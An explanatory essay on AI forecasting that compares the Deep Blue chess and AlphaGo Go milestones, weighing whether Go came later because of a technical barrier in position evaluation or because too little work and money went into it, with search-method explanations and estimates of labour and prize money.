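# Forecasting the time between AI milestones: technical barriers and lack of investment

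## Chess in 1997, Go in 2016: what needs explaining

Artificial intelligence (AI) has overtaken people at different tasks in different decades, and forecasters study the intervals for clues about the tasks that remain. In this kind of work, a milestone is a stated, checkable level of AI performance, such as beating the world champion at a game, and a lag is the time between two milestones. In the best-known example, a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, but none beat a top professional at Go until 2016. Go is an East Asian board game in which two players surround territory with black and white stones.

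There are two main explanations for why Go came later than chess. Go may have required something that chess had not and that nobody had in 1997, such as a new technique or a much faster machine. Or programmers may have spent decades on chess and far less time on Go, until a rich company assigned a proper team to Go and succeeded. The difference matters to forecasters because investment in AI keeps changing. A surge of money should bring other late milestones forward quickly if Go was late mainly because too few people worked on it, but might achieve very little for years if Go required a new idea.

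### The matches and the hundred-year forecast

IBM's engineers built Deep Blue to beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. In Philadelphia in February 1996, it won the first game but lost the match 4–2. The team then improved its evaluation function (the part of a program that estimates who is winning without playing the game out), extended its endgame databases and hired more grandmasters as advisers. In May 1997, Deep Blue won a six-game rematch in New York 3.5–2.5. According to IBM's *Deep Blue*, a company history, no computer had previously beaten a reigning champion in a match under standard tournament time controls. Some writers, including Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, date the victory to 1996, but Kasparov lost only one game to Deep Blue that year.

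The Go program was AlphaGo, from the laboratory Google DeepMind. In October 2015 it beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0, the first win by a computer over a professional on a full-sized board without a handicap. In March 2016, in Seoul, it beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. Lee was one of the best players alive, though not the top-ranked one, and the results of 2017 left less room for doubt. That January a newer version, AlphaGo Master, won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals, at short time limits. In May it beat Ke Jie, then first in the world rankings, 3–0 in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. (The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* has the Ke Jie match in March, but Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, DeepMind's own announcement, were writing from the event on 27 May.)

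Hardly anyone quoted in the press after Deep Blue's victory expected a computer to beat a Go champion as soon as 2016. "It may be a hundred years before a computer beats humans at Go", the astrophysicist and Go enthusiast Piet Hut said in The New York Times' *To Test a Powerful Computer, Play an Ancient Game* (1997), adding that it might take even longer. Hut based this prediction on the weakness of existing programs, since a reasonably intelligent person could learn the game and beat all of them within a few months. A foundation in Taiwan had offered about $1.4 million for a program that could beat a human champion, but nobody ever collected the prize. In the newspaper's *To Beat Go Champion, Google's Program Needed a Human Army* (2016), Hut said, "I was way off, clearly, with my prediction".

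Hut was off by about eighty years. Others came much closer, though they made their forecasts later and with more data. *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, which the policy researcher Miles Brundage wrote just before the Lee Sedol match, cites a 2011 forecast by Hiroshi Yamashita. Yamashita extended the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted that they would overtake humans in four years, which was one year too early. Experts had also been too cautious about chess. In 1988, Kasparov claimed that no computer had a chance of beating him before 2000.

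### Measuring strength

To say when a program passed the best human, one needs a scale. Chess players use the Elo rating, on which the difference between two ratings predicts the expected score. If one player's rating is higher by D points, that player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A player with a 200-point lead is expected to score about 0.76 points per game. Beginners are rated around 800 and the average player around 1500. The highest rating any human had reached by 2020 was Magnus Carlsen's 2882, in May 2014.

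Researchers rate Go programs on the same kind of scale. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues rated AlphaGo Master at 4,858 and its successor, AlphaGo Zero, at 5,185. That 327-point gap predicts that AlphaGo Zero would score about 87 percent against AlphaGo Master, and it won 89 games in a 100-game match. Ratings are comparable only among players who have faced each other or are linked through common opponents, so a Go rating of 3,700 can't be compared with a chess rating of 3,700.

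Human Go players mostly use ranks. Kyu grades count down from about 30 for a beginner to 1, and amateur dan grades then count up from 1 to about 7. Professionals have a separate dan scale that ends at 9. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board, roughly one for each amateur rank of difference, so the number of stones a program needs against a professional measures how much weaker it is.

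### How long did each game take?

Lee Sedol lost to a computer about 19 years after Kasparov did. That gap ignores when work on each game began. AI Impacts, a research project that collects historical evidence for AI forecasting, has tried to measure how long each game took from the start of that work, and by its dates most of the difference disappears.

*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) starts from 1957, when Alex Bernstein's program for an IBM 704 became the first to play complete games on a computer, at an estimated 800 Elo. It ends 49 years later, in 2006, when a program called Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's rating list, against 2851 for Kasparov, the best human rating then on record. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) puts the first Go program in 1968 and superhuman play in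 2017, also 49 years apart.

The reason to date superhuman chess to 2006 rather than 1997 is that Deep Blue's narrow match win over Kasparov doesn't establish that it had a higher rating. Its 3.5 points out of 6 would correspond to a lead of about 58 Elo points if the score were exactly representative, but six games are far too few to show that it was. The 2006 date is also open to question, because it compares Kasparov's rating of 2851, earned against people, with ratings on the Swedish list, which programs earn against other programs. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a separate reconstruction of the same list, gives the date some support, with a program named Shredder 9 passing the human level in 2005 on an ordinary desktop processor. But AI Impacts has not been consistent about the date, and its *Historic trends in chess AI* has chess programs becoming superhuman in 1997.

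The end point for Go is more certain. Grace noted that AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had played Ke Jie by 89 games to 11. Under the Elo formula, that score implies a lead of about 363 points. AlphaGo Zero was therefore stronger than Ke Jie unless the earlier version was more than 363 points weaker than him, which it presumably wasn't, since it had just beaten him 3–0.

The starting dates are less certain. The 800 Elo for 1957 comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec, and AI Impacts could not find a source for the chart. Alan Turing had published a program in 1951 that could play a whole game, though a person had to work out the moves on paper. A member of the Deep Blue team told Scientific American that beating the champion had taken the field 50 years, which puts the start even earlier. In Go, the 1968 program was Albert Zobrist's, and it could just beat a beginner. But *Computer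 Go* (Bouzy and Cazenave, 2001), a survey by two researchers who wrote Go programs, traces the first program to D. Lefkovitz in 1960. Little is known about how that program played.

| Start | Finish | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' first program | Win over a champion or top professional | 40 years (1957–1997) | 48 years (1968–2016) |
| AI Impacts' first program | Stronger than the best human | 49 years (1957–2006) | 49 years (1968–2017) |
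| Earliest program on record | Win over a champion or top professional | 46 years (1951–1997) | 56 years (1960–2016) |
| Earliest program on record | Stronger than the best human | 55 years (1951–2006) | 57 years (1960–2017) |
| Beginner level | Stronger than the best human | 49 years (1957–2006) | over 30 years (before 1987–2017) |

So the matching 49-year figures depend heavily on the choice of endpoint. If the famous matches are the endpoints, Go took eight to ten years longer than chess. The 2006 and 2017 dates also involve very different hardware. Rybka earned its rating on a home computer, while AlphaGo Master ran on four of Google's specialised chips. If AI Impacts had used the date when a Go program on an ordinary PC passed the best human, it would presumably be later than 2017.

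Missing records are the main reason the last row seems to point the other way, with Go crossing the human range faster than chess. Grace could establish only that programs had passed beginner level by 1987. The British Go Association rates a program that Jon Diamond wrote in 1973 at about 20 to 25 kyu, which is above a raw beginner. Counting from that program, Go took at least 44 years to cross the range.

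### Why the later start does not settle the matter

On AI Impacts' dates, Go programming began 11 years after chess programming and finished 11 years after it, so the two took equally long. If the two games had been equally hard and equally well staffed, Go should have taken fewer years because it started later. Zobrist in 1968 had better computers than Bernstein in 1957, and Go programmers could use methods already worked out for chess and checkers. Diamond's 1973 program, for example, used alpha-beta search, the standard way of skipping lines of play that cannot affect the choice of move. Thompson and colleagues estimate that AlphaGo also had some 7,500 times the computing power of Deep Blue, with about 75 times as many processors, each about 100 times better.

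Computer chess was far ahead of computer Go at the same age. In 1987, thirty years after Bernstein's program, a chess machine called ChipTest won the North American computer championship, and its successor Deep Thought later beat a grandmaster. In 1998, thirty years after Zobrist's program, very strong Go players could still beat the programs after giving them 25 to 30 stones, a handicap that human players almost never use with each other. Whatever held Go back was therefore already having an effect by 1998, and the programs went from that level to beating Lee Sedol in 18 years.

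Years are also a poor measure of work, because all these totals give a year in which one enthusiast writes a Go program at home the same weight as a year in which a company employs a full team.

### Barrier and neglect

A technical barrier is a lack of ideas, computing power or data without which more work on a task brings little progress. Neglect is slow progress because few people or little money went into a task that known methods could have advanced. If neglect explains the slow progress in Go, extra researchers in 1997, say, would have made Go programs a good deal stronger. If a technical barrier explains it, they would mostly have got stuck where their colleagues were stuck.

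Both explanations, neglect and technical difficulty, were in print long before AlphaGo. ChessBase's *Forget chess* (2002) blamed neglect, arguing that more than a hundred teams had worked on chess over fifty years, that computer Go was newer, and that brute calculation would probably succeed there too. David Fotland, who wrote the leading program Many Faces of Go, thought that brute-force search was worthless for Go and that a program would have to play "smart like a person". Bouzy and Cazenave considered whether neglect explained the weakness of programs on the small 9×9 board and rejected the idea because they thought the difficulty lay in judging who is ahead. AlphaGo did not fully support either view. Its designers kept a large search but guided it with neural networks, programs that learn from examples, trained on millions of human moves.

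A common barrier holds back several milestones at once. According to the 2016 New York Times article, automatic translation and useful speech recognition also seemed distant in 1997. Statistical learning from large collections of examples later advanced both, as well as Go. When one milestone is reached, a forecaster has reason to expect others that the same barrier held back.

The effect of more investment on the next milestone depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is neglect, progress responds fairly steadily, and doubling the work done each year should roughly halve the remaining time, though duplicated work between teams would reduce the gain. The timing is much harder to predict if the field is missing an idea. More researchers raise the chance that someone finds it in a given year, but progress may stay flat for a long time and then jump, and the idea may come from people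 working on something else.

Computing power is easier to buy, within limits. If the price of a given amount halves every two years and nothing else is missing, a tenfold budget brings the milestone forward by between six and seven years. That budget would not have been enough to match AlphaGo's hardware in 1997, which Thompson and colleagues estimate would have taken the equivalent of 7,500 Deep Blues. Money can help with missing data when somebody can collect or generate the examples, but it helps very little when the events to learn from are rare.

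More of one input can also make up for a shortage of another, so it is hard to tell from a single case which shortage mattered. The first AlphaGo learned from a large archive of online games, and in early 2016 Brundage could reasonably wonder whether the archive had made it possible. A year and a half later, Silver and colleagues reported that AlphaGo Zero had learned from 4.9 million games against itself, with no human games, and after three days of training had won 100–0 against the version that defeated Lee Sedol. Better ideas had made up for the lack of human data and allowed the program to play on 4 specialised chips, where the older version had used 48.

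In 2016, DeepMind applied new methods, far more hardware and an unusually large team to Go, so all the candidate causes changed at once. Brundage therefore argued that nobody should judge the size of such an advance without first adjusting for hardware, data and effort. He also doubted that AlphaGo's algorithms could have produced a superhuman player on the machines of 10 or 20 years before. If he is right, lack of investment cannot fully explain why there was no superhuman Go program in 1997, though it might explain some of the delay after that.

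## What made Go harder for the methods that won at chess

Programmers knew the method that won at chess decades before they had a machine fast enough to beat a champion with it. The method searches through possible moves and uses an evaluation function to score the positions where the search stops. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020), a textbook on game-playing programs, traces it from a 1952 paper by Alan Turing to Deep Blue. It also produced superhuman programs for checkers and Othello, but club players could beat the Go programs that used it. The argument for a technical barrier is that more work on the same method would not have changed that.

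### The cost of looking ahead

Minimax search starts from the current position and lists every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to a chosen depth. The program scores the positions at the bottom of this tree by how good they are for the program, then works back up. Each earlier position gets the highest score among its continuations if it is the program's turn, and the lowest if it is the opponent's, because a good opponent will choose the move that is worst for the program.

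A game tree of depth d has about b^d positions at the bottom, where b is the branching factor (the average number of legal moves in a position) and d is the number of half-moves (one move by one player). *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), the paper that introduced AlphaGo, puts b at about 35 in chess and 250 in Go, and the length of a game at about 80 and 150 half-moves. The complete trees would end in about 10^123 positions for chess and 10^360 for Go. No machine could search either tree, so their sizes don't explain why chess programs won and Go programs lost. A more useful comparison is how far ahead a program can look in the few minutes it has for a move.

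Alpha-beta pruning lets the search reach the same result with much less computation. Suppose a chess program has found that move A leads at worst to an even position. It then considers move B and finds that the opponent can reply by winning a knight. It can drop B without checking the opponent's other replies, because B is already worse than A.

The saving is greatest when the program happens to try the best moves first. To prove that it can get at least a certain score, it then needs only one good move of its own at each turn, but every reply by the opponent. To prove that it can't get more, it needs all its own moves, but only one good reply to each. In both proofs the tree branches only at every second half-move, so the search visits about b^(d/2) final positions instead of b^d. (The two proofs together take about twice that, which makes no difference to the comparison between the games.)

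Deep Blue examined about 200 million positions a second, according to Scientific American's *How the Computer Beat the Go Master*. At that speed, searching ten half-moves ahead would take the following times.

| Ten half-moves ahead | Chess | Go |
|---|---|---|
| Positions without pruning (b^10) | 2.8 × 10^15 | 9.5 × 10^23 |
| Time without pruning | 160 days | 151 million years |
| Positions with the best possible pruning (b^5) | 53 million | 980 billion |
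| Time with the best possible pruning | 0.26 seconds | 81 minutes |

Bouzy and Cazenave say Deep Blue examined about a billion positions a second. That speed would cut all these times to a fifth but leave the ratio between Go and chess unchanged. To look ten half-moves ahead in the same time as a chess program, a Go program needs a machine about 18,600 times as fast. If machines doubled in speed every two years, that would take about 28 years.

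The gap looks smaller when measured by search depth in a fixed time. With three minutes per move and perfect pruning, a machine as fast as Deep Blue would search nearly 14 half-moves ahead in chess and nearly 9 in Go. A chess program that searched only 9 half-moves ahead would be weaker than Deep Blue, but it would still be hard for most club players to beat. The branching factor alone therefore doesn't seem enough to explain how Go programs could lose with 25 extra stones on the board.

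### Why a Go position was hard to score

The small 9×9 board gives better evidence that size was not the main obstacle. By the estimates Bouzy and Cazenave used, solving 9×9 Go would take a tree of about 10^85 positions, compared with 10^123 for chess. Yet in 2001, four years after Deep Blue's victory, the best 9×9 programs were still far weaker than good human players. Researchers had already solved go-moku, or five in a row, on a 15×15 board, which has many more possible positions than chess. These comparisons don't rule out neglect, since fewer people had worked on 9×9 Go than on chess, but they show that a small tree was not enough for the methods that won at chess to work.

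A chess program can quickly estimate who is winning with a crude evaluation function, which counts 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, then subtracts the opponent's total. Serious programs also consider the placement of the pieces, the pawn structure and the safety of the king. The function can be crude because the search corrects many of its mistakes. *Neural Networks for Chess* (Klein, 2022) gives the example of a classic bishop sacrifice. The position before the sacrifice looks almost even, but a program that searches a few moves further reaches positions where White has won material or given checkmate, which any evaluation function can score.

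Go stones are all alike, and they don't move. A stone's value depends on whether its group will survive and how much territory it will help surround, which may stay unclear for a hundred moves. Jonathan Schaeffer, Martin Müller and Akihiro Kishimoto, who worked on Go programs at the University of Alberta, considered this a bigger problem than the number of moves. In their IEEE Spectrum article *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, written before AlphaGo, they explained that human players judge a position by combining detailed tactical knowledge with a view of the whole board.

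A program can score a Go position by giving Black a point for each black stone and each empty point that touches only black stones, and doing the same for White. Bouzy and Cazenave found that this simple count is right only once the players have filled in nearly the whole board. Human players agree on the result and stop after about 250 moves on a full-size board, because they can see which stones can't be saved. A program playing against itself needed about 720 moves to reach positions that the count could score correctly, which was further than any search could look ahead.

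Programmers therefore tried to write down what human players see. Bouzy's program Indigo first joined stones into groups, using small local searches to check whether the opponent could cut them apart. It then counted each group's eyes, which are enclosed empty spaces, two of which make a group safe. It compared weak groups with neighbouring enemy groups, marked some of them as dead, gave their points to the other side and started again. When no more groups died, it added up the score. An error about one large group could make the program score a lost position as won.

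This kind of evaluation was also slow, because scoring a single position required further searches. The leading programs therefore searched the whole board very little. Handtalk, which won several world championships for Go programs, considered about four moves in its whole-board search. Go4++ tried about 40 moves, scored the position after each and played the one with the highest score.

Extra programmers would probably have improved these functions. But every team had built its own, many kept theirs secret, and researchers had not agreed on what counts as a group. Ten times as many people working in the same way would therefore have been unlikely to produce anything like Deep Blue for Go.

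### Random games instead of a score

Monte Carlo tree search avoids the evaluation problem by playing random legal moves for both sides from a given position until the game ends, when the score is easy to count. One such game, called a playout, provides almost no evidence of who is ahead, but thousands of them give a rough estimate. If Black wins 73 percent of the playouts from one position and 54 percent from another, the first position is probably better for Black.

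The physicist Bernd Brügmann tried evaluating Go moves by averaging the results of simulated games, or playouts, thirteen years before the method changed computer Go. *Monte Carlo Go* (Brügmann, 1993) described a program called Gobble that used no Go knowledge beyond the rules and reached about 25 kyu on a 9×9 board, roughly the level of a novice. Brügmann admitted that the idea might sound ridiculous at first. It also needed a lot of computing, because the error of an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of games. For a move that wins about half its playouts, the standard error is 5 percentage points after 100 playouts and half a point after 10,000.

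What Brügmann's program lacked was a good way to decide which lines of play deserved more playouts. Rémi Coulom supplied the tree search in 2006. In the same year, Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published UCT, the best-known rule for choosing what to explore. The program repeats four steps as often as time allows:

1. It walks down the tree of moves it has examined so far, choosing a move at each position by the selection rule.
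2. From the position where the walk ends, it plays a random game to the finish.
3. It records the win or loss at every position it passed on the way.
4. It adds a new position to the tree.

The UCT rule picks the move i with the highest value of

w_i / n_i + c √(ln N / n_i),

where n_i is the number of playouts that began with move i, w_i is how many of them were wins, N is the number of playouts from the current position, and c is a constant that the programmer sets. The first term favours moves that have done well. The second favours moves that the program has hardly tried.

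Suppose c is 1 and move A has won 54 of 90 playouts, while move B has won 4 of 10. A scores 0.60 + 0.23 = 0.83 and B scores 0.40 + 0.68 = 1.08, so the program tries B next. If B keeps winning only 40 percent of the time, its second term shrinks, and after about 16 more playouts the program goes back to A. The tree therefore grows deeper along good lines than along bad ones. With unlimited time, the method converges to perfect play.

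Go programs improved quickly once they used Monte Carlo tree search. In a tournament run by Silver and colleagues, GNU Go, which used the best search methods from before 2006, had an Elo rating of 431. The four programs that used Monte Carlo tree search were rated 1148 (Fuego), 1298 (Pachi), 1888 (Zen) and 1929 (Crazy Stone). Part of their lead came from hardware, since GNU Go ran on one processor and the others on 8 to 32, and part came from patterns that some of them had learned from human games. Still, even Fuego was 717 points ahead of GNU Go, enough to win about 98 percent of their games.

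Programs became strong on the 9×9 board almost as soon as they had a substitute for evaluation, which fits the diagnosis that evaluation was the obstacle there. In August 2009, Fuego beat Chou Chun-hsun, one of the world's best players, in a 9×9 game without a handicap, and the top programs were soon level with the best humans at that size. On the full board, Crazy Stone could beat a top professional only with a four-stone handicap. The Alberta researchers wrote in IEEE Spectrum that progress had slowed after the first few years.

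The thirteen years between Gobble and Coulom's program partly support the neglect explanation. Faster machines made playouts more useful, but researchers could have devised the selection rule without them. The approach's promise was already public in 2001, when Bouzy and Cazenave's survey reported that a very simple program using random games beat much more complicated conventional programs on the 9×9 board. A larger field would probably have followed up on this result sooner.

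### What AlphaGo added

DeepMind's team kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two kinds of neural network. A policy network assigns a probability to each legal move in a position, so the search can concentrate on a few moves instead of 250. A value network estimates who will win from a position, so it serves as an evaluation function.

The team first trained a policy network on about 30 million positions from games between strong amateurs to predict the human's move. On new positions, the network was right 57.0 percent of the time, against 44.4 percent for the best earlier system. A much simpler predictor for use in playouts was right only 24.2 percent of the time, but it took 2 microseconds per move, compared with the network's 3 milliseconds.

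Next, a copy of the policy network played against earlier versions of itself, and the team adjusted it towards the moves that won. The copy beat the original in more than 80 percent of games. It also won 85 percent against Pachi, although Pachi ran 100,000 playouts for every move and the network did no searching.

The value network was harder to train. When the team trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone and share the same outcome. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games but 0.37 on new ones. The team then had the improved policy network play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. The error was now 0.226 on the training positions and 0.234 on new ones, so the network generalised much better. One evaluation by the value network was almost as accurate as averaging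 many playouts by the strong policy network, and used about a fifteen-thousandth of the computation.

In the finished program, the search picks the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of the move so far, and u is a bonus proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the probability from the policy network and N is the number of times the search has tried the move. When the search reaches a new position, it scores the position by averaging the value network's estimate and the result of one playout.

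Silver and colleagues also measured the program's strength with some of these parts removed. Every version ran on a single machine, and those that searched had five seconds per move.

| Version of AlphaGo | Elo |
|---|---|
| Complete program | 2890 |
| Without the value network | 2416 |
| Without playouts | 2177 |
| Without the policy network | 2077 |
| Value network only, with search | 1655 |
| Policy network only, no search | 1517 |
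| Playouts only, with search | 1457 |

On the same scale, the European champion Fan Hui was rated 2908, so the complete program on one machine was about as strong as he was. It needed all three parts to reach that level. The strongest incomplete version, which lacked the value network, would have had an expected score of about 6 percent against him.

Evaluation was only part of the difficulty. Removing the value network did the least damage, lowering the program's rating by 474 points, while removing the policy network lowered it by 813. One reason is that the program could still use playouts to evaluate positions. The other is that the number of possible moves mattered on the full board. Playouts had been enough for 9×9 Go, where a player never has more than 81 places to play, but the full game also required a way to ignore most of its 250 moves. Even the versions without the policy network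 had some help with this from a simpler predictor based on patterns of stones.

These figures show how much this particular design relied on each part, but another design might have managed without that part. Removing playouts lowered the rating by 713 points, yet the much stronger AlphaGo Zero used no playouts and had a single network for both jobs.

### Did chess face the same barrier?

DeepMind turned AlphaGo Zero's method into AlphaZero, a program that learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go with one algorithm, starting from the rules and playing against itself. Its success is weak evidence that a common barrier had held back all three games, because chess programs had been beating world champions for two decades without AlphaZero's method.

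AlphaZero's results suggest how much conventional chess programs could still improve. *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (Tanksley and Wunsch, 2019) reports that AlphaZero trained for nine hours and then played 1,000 games against Stockfish, the strongest conventional chess program, winning 155, drawing 839 and losing 6. That is a score of 57 percent, or an Elo lead of about 52 points. In Go, AlphaGo running on one machine was 961 Elo points ahead of Crazy Stone, its strongest rival.

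The two leads are not strictly comparable. Top chess programs draw most of their games, which keeps rating differences small, and Stockfish benefited from decades of work on chess programs. But the difference is so large that it seems safe to conclude that learned evaluation made a good chess program somewhat better, while it took Go programs from strong amateur to professional level.

Chess programs had the same weakness as Go programs, in a milder form. Klein describes a 2008 game in which Rybka, by then rated above any human, lost to the grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura. The pawns had locked the position, and Rybka, which was ahead in material, made a bad move to avoid a draw because it failed to detect that its position was worse. When Shredder's programmer asked a strong player what was wrong with some of that chess program's moves, so that he could fix the problem, the player said only that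 "you just don't play like that".

Both games had the barrier, but chess programs could get around it. Counting pieces was a good enough guide for a fast search, and few human games stay locked long enough to expose the weakness. Go had no substitute that was quick to compute until playouts in 2006, and those worked poorly on the full board. Chess programmers eventually adopted learned evaluation as well. By 2022, according to Klein, the strongest chess program was a version of Stockfish that combined the old alpha-beta search with a small neural network and could run on a home computer.

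This makes one milestone a weaker basis for forecasting another. Two tasks can share a barrier and still be solved twenty years apart if one of them has a workaround. Inferring from the harder task to the easier one is safer, because a new method that succeeds on the task without a workaround will probably help with the other too, as it did in chess.

### Old ideas on faster machines

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding good results), sees less difference between the two games. Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that chess researchers spent years building human knowledge into their programs, only for massive search to work better, and that Go followed the same pattern, "only delayed by a further 20 years". On this reading, computer Go got plenty of work, but much of it went into methods that proved useless once somebody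 applied search at scale, so more researchers would have helped only if they had worked on other methods.

Sutton is right about most of the hand-written Go knowledge, which the strongest later programs did not use. Search is a weaker explanation for AlphaGo's success. AlphaGo examined thousands of times fewer positions in its match with Fan Hui than Deep Blue had against Kasparov, and its policy network could beat Pachi without any search. Sutton also counts learning as a way to turn computing power into better play, and his argument fits both games once learning is included. If so, the 20-year gap was mostly the time it took for learning to become practical, which chess had not needed.

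The first AlphaGo, in 2016, also still relied partly on human knowledge. It learned from human games, and its networks received 48 layers of information about the board, including how many stones a move would capture and whether a common capturing sequence would work. When the team cut these to 4 layers, the program won only 15 percent of its games against the standard version. AlphaGo Zero later learned without human games or this kind of added Go knowledge.

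Others have argued that AlphaGo's success at Go did not depend on new ideas. Writing in Scientific American during the Lee Sedol match, the neuroscientist Christof Koch found no "genuinely novel insights or breakthroughs" in its algorithms, only older methods, excellent engineering and powerful but fairly standard hardware. Earlier research gives his view considerable support. Researchers had trained neural networks to evaluate Go positions by 1994, and by about the same time a network had taught itself to play backgammon as well as the best humans. Tanksley and Wunsch cite a 1997 paper on learning Go through self-play and a 1999 paper on using a network to narrow down the moves. They add that nobody had scaled these systems up to anything near AlphaGo's size. The dates are not in dispute, though Wunsch has an interest in the claim because he was an author of both papers.

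Those early networks played badly, reaching only a weak kyu level on small boards. Plaat recalls that games researchers generally thought neural networks were too slow and inaccurate to be useful, and many disappointing student projects seemed to confirm this. That changed in the 2010s with graphics processors (GPUs), chips that can run a neural network many times faster than an ordinary processor. DeepMind's team used 50 GPUs for about four weeks to train AlphaGo's main networks. The finished program also needed GPUs during play. Its rating was 2890 with eight GPUs, 2738 with two, and 2181 with one.

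Koch's argument goes too far in one respect, because some of the progress came from better methods on similar machines. A network trained only on human games, published in 2015 by a group that included several of AlphaGo's developers, won 11 percent of its games against Pachi, while the version improved by self-play won 85 percent. Training the value network on only one position per game was a simple idea that made it much more accurate. Monte Carlo tree search, which the whole design depended on, did not exist in 1997.

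A well-funded Go project in 1997 would have had several of the right ideas available, but it could not have afforded the computing power to find out which they were. If a neural network played at a weak kyu level, researchers could not tell from its play whether the method was hopeless or the computer was a thousand times too slow. This made spending on Go hard to justify, so the technical barrier may have caused part of the lack of investment.

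## How much work and money each game received

Nobody recorded how much time and money people put into chess and Go programs, so any argument that a game was neglected has to rest on rough measures such as team sizes, prizes and tournament entries. Grace (2013) pointed out in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that even when a chess program has a single author, it isn't clear how much time the author spent on it or how many of the ideas came from other people.

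### Chess

Large organisations supported computer chess long before Deep Blue. Hsu (1999), who designed Deep Blue's chips, listed its main predecessors. Belle, a special-purpose machine from Bell Laboratories, reached national master level in the early 1980s. The top programs of the mid-1980s were Cray Blitz, which ran on a Cray supercomputer, and Hitech, another special-purpose machine. Hsu's machines then led the field for about ten years, starting with ChipTest in 1986 and Deep Thought in 1988. IBM Research spent three years designing a new chip for the 1996 match with Kasparov and heavily revised it for the rematch, in which Deep Blue used 480 of the chips.

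There seems to be no reliable public figure for what IBM spent. The company could have spent more, since Hsu estimated that enough money would have bought a machine over a hundred times as fast with the same chips. Labour is slightly easier to estimate. According to Scientific American, a dedicated team worked on the project for ten years. The team had three principal designers (Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane), which suggests something like 30 person-years, plus the time of the other engineers, managers and grandmasters who helped.

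Prize money was a minor part of the investment in chess. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin offered $100,000 for the first program to beat a world champion, and Deep Blue's designers collected it in 1997. Deep Thought had won a smaller Fredkin prize for achieving a rating above 2650, which is grandmaster level, over 25 consecutive games in 1988.

Many other people wrote chess programs without a large company behind them, and later programmers could build on their work. Houdini, the top-rated chess program in 2013, had a single author, Robert Houdart. In an interview quoted by Grace, Houdart said that a programmer twenty years earlier had to invent every part of a chess program, whereas ideas and examples were now available online. He credited two open-source programs with much of Houdini's strength. Counting Houdini as one person's work would therefore leave out most of the effort behind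 it. Grace could not confirm that this sharing had sped up progress in computer chess as a whole, because ratings show no general jump after open-source programs became common.

### Go

Most Go programs came from much smaller projects. Grace named 14 leading programs in 2013. Individuals or pairs had written nine of them, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Many Faces of Go, and university groups had written the other five.

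The older record looks similar. A list of tournament results from 1987 to 2001 on Smart Games, the website of the Go programmer David Fotland, covers 39 entrants who competed more than once or finished in the top five. Of these, 38 are listed under a person's name. The exception is a "Japanese AI Team", whose program GOG came fourth in 1992, behind three programs listed under individuals. The list is incomplete (it leaves out KCC Igo, which won a major tournament in Tokyo in 1999), and some of the people named probably had help.

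Computer Go had many tournaments. Bouzy and Cazenave report that up to 40 programs entered some competitions in the 1990s. Most events were smaller, and the University of Alberta's *Computer Go Tournament Results* lists between 6 and 18 entrants at each international event from late 1999 to 2001.

The best-known prizes came from the Ing Foundation in Taiwan, which ran a yearly world championship for Go programs. The winner then played three local youth champions, typically about 12 years old and ranked amateur 5 or 6 dan. Programs started with a large handicap, and each time one won, the next prize was for winning with a smaller handicap.

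| Extra moves for the program | Prize (Taiwanese dollars) | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 100,000 | Goliath, 1991 |
| 14 | 150,000 | Handtalk, 1995 |
| 12 | 200,000 | Handtalk, 1995 |
| 10 | 250,000 | Handtalk, 1997 |
| 8 | 400,000 | nobody |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | nobody |
| none, against a top professional | 40,000,000 | nobody |

The top prize was worth US$1.6 million at Fotland's exchange rate. Computer-go.info's *Million-dollar prize on offer*, which covers the 1998 event, gives its value as over US$1 million. Both figures are more than ten times the Fredkin prize. At first sight, the prize is strong evidence against neglect, since it gave anyone who could have beaten a champion with known methods a good reason to do so.

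But the prize offer ran only through 2000. In 1997, the best program still needed ten extra moves against children. Go programs were improving by about one stone a year. At that rate, they would have needed until about 2007 to play those children on even terms, and longer to beat a top professional, so the prize gave investors little reason to fund a team. The Taipei Times (2006) reported that the deadline passed with the money unclaimed. According to computer-go.info's *2000 Ing Computer Goe World Championships*, the winner of the last championship, Wulu, lost all three of its games against local youngsters with a nine-stone handicap.

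The prizes that programmers actually won were small. The four successful challenges paid 700,000 Taiwanese dollars in total, or about US$28,000. The yearly championship paid about US$10,000, split among the top three programs, and the five FOST Cups, a rival series in Japan, paid about US$27,000 each. If the championship always paid that much, the prizes totaled roughly US$320,000 over fifteen years, perhaps enough to pay three or four engineers for one year. Some programmers also sold their programs to the public, as chess programmers did, but reliable sales figures don't seem to exist for either game.

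### Adding up the labour

Brundage estimated that 15 to 20 people worked on AlphaGo, far more than on any earlier Go program, and thought that only projects like Deep Blue were comparable in effort. DeepMind has not published how many hours the team worked.

The estimates below are therefore crude. Those for Deep Blue, the tournament entrants and AlphaGo could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

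| Work | Labour in person-years | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest Go program of the 1970s | 7 | its designer's figure |
| Nemesis, a similar Go program for a PC | 1 | its designer's figure |
| Deep Blue and its predecessors | about 30 | three main designers for ten years |
| Entrants in Go tournaments, 1987–2000 | about 110 | 16 programmers a year, half their time |
| AlphaGo, up to the Fan Hui match | 30–40 | 15–20 people for two years |

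By these figures, the Deep Blue and AlphaGo teams did roughly the same amount of work, and no single Go project before AlphaGo came close. This is the best evidence that Go was neglected. Even if the figures were off by a factor of two, the 1970s program that Bruce Wilcox built with a colleague would not be on Deep Blue's scale.
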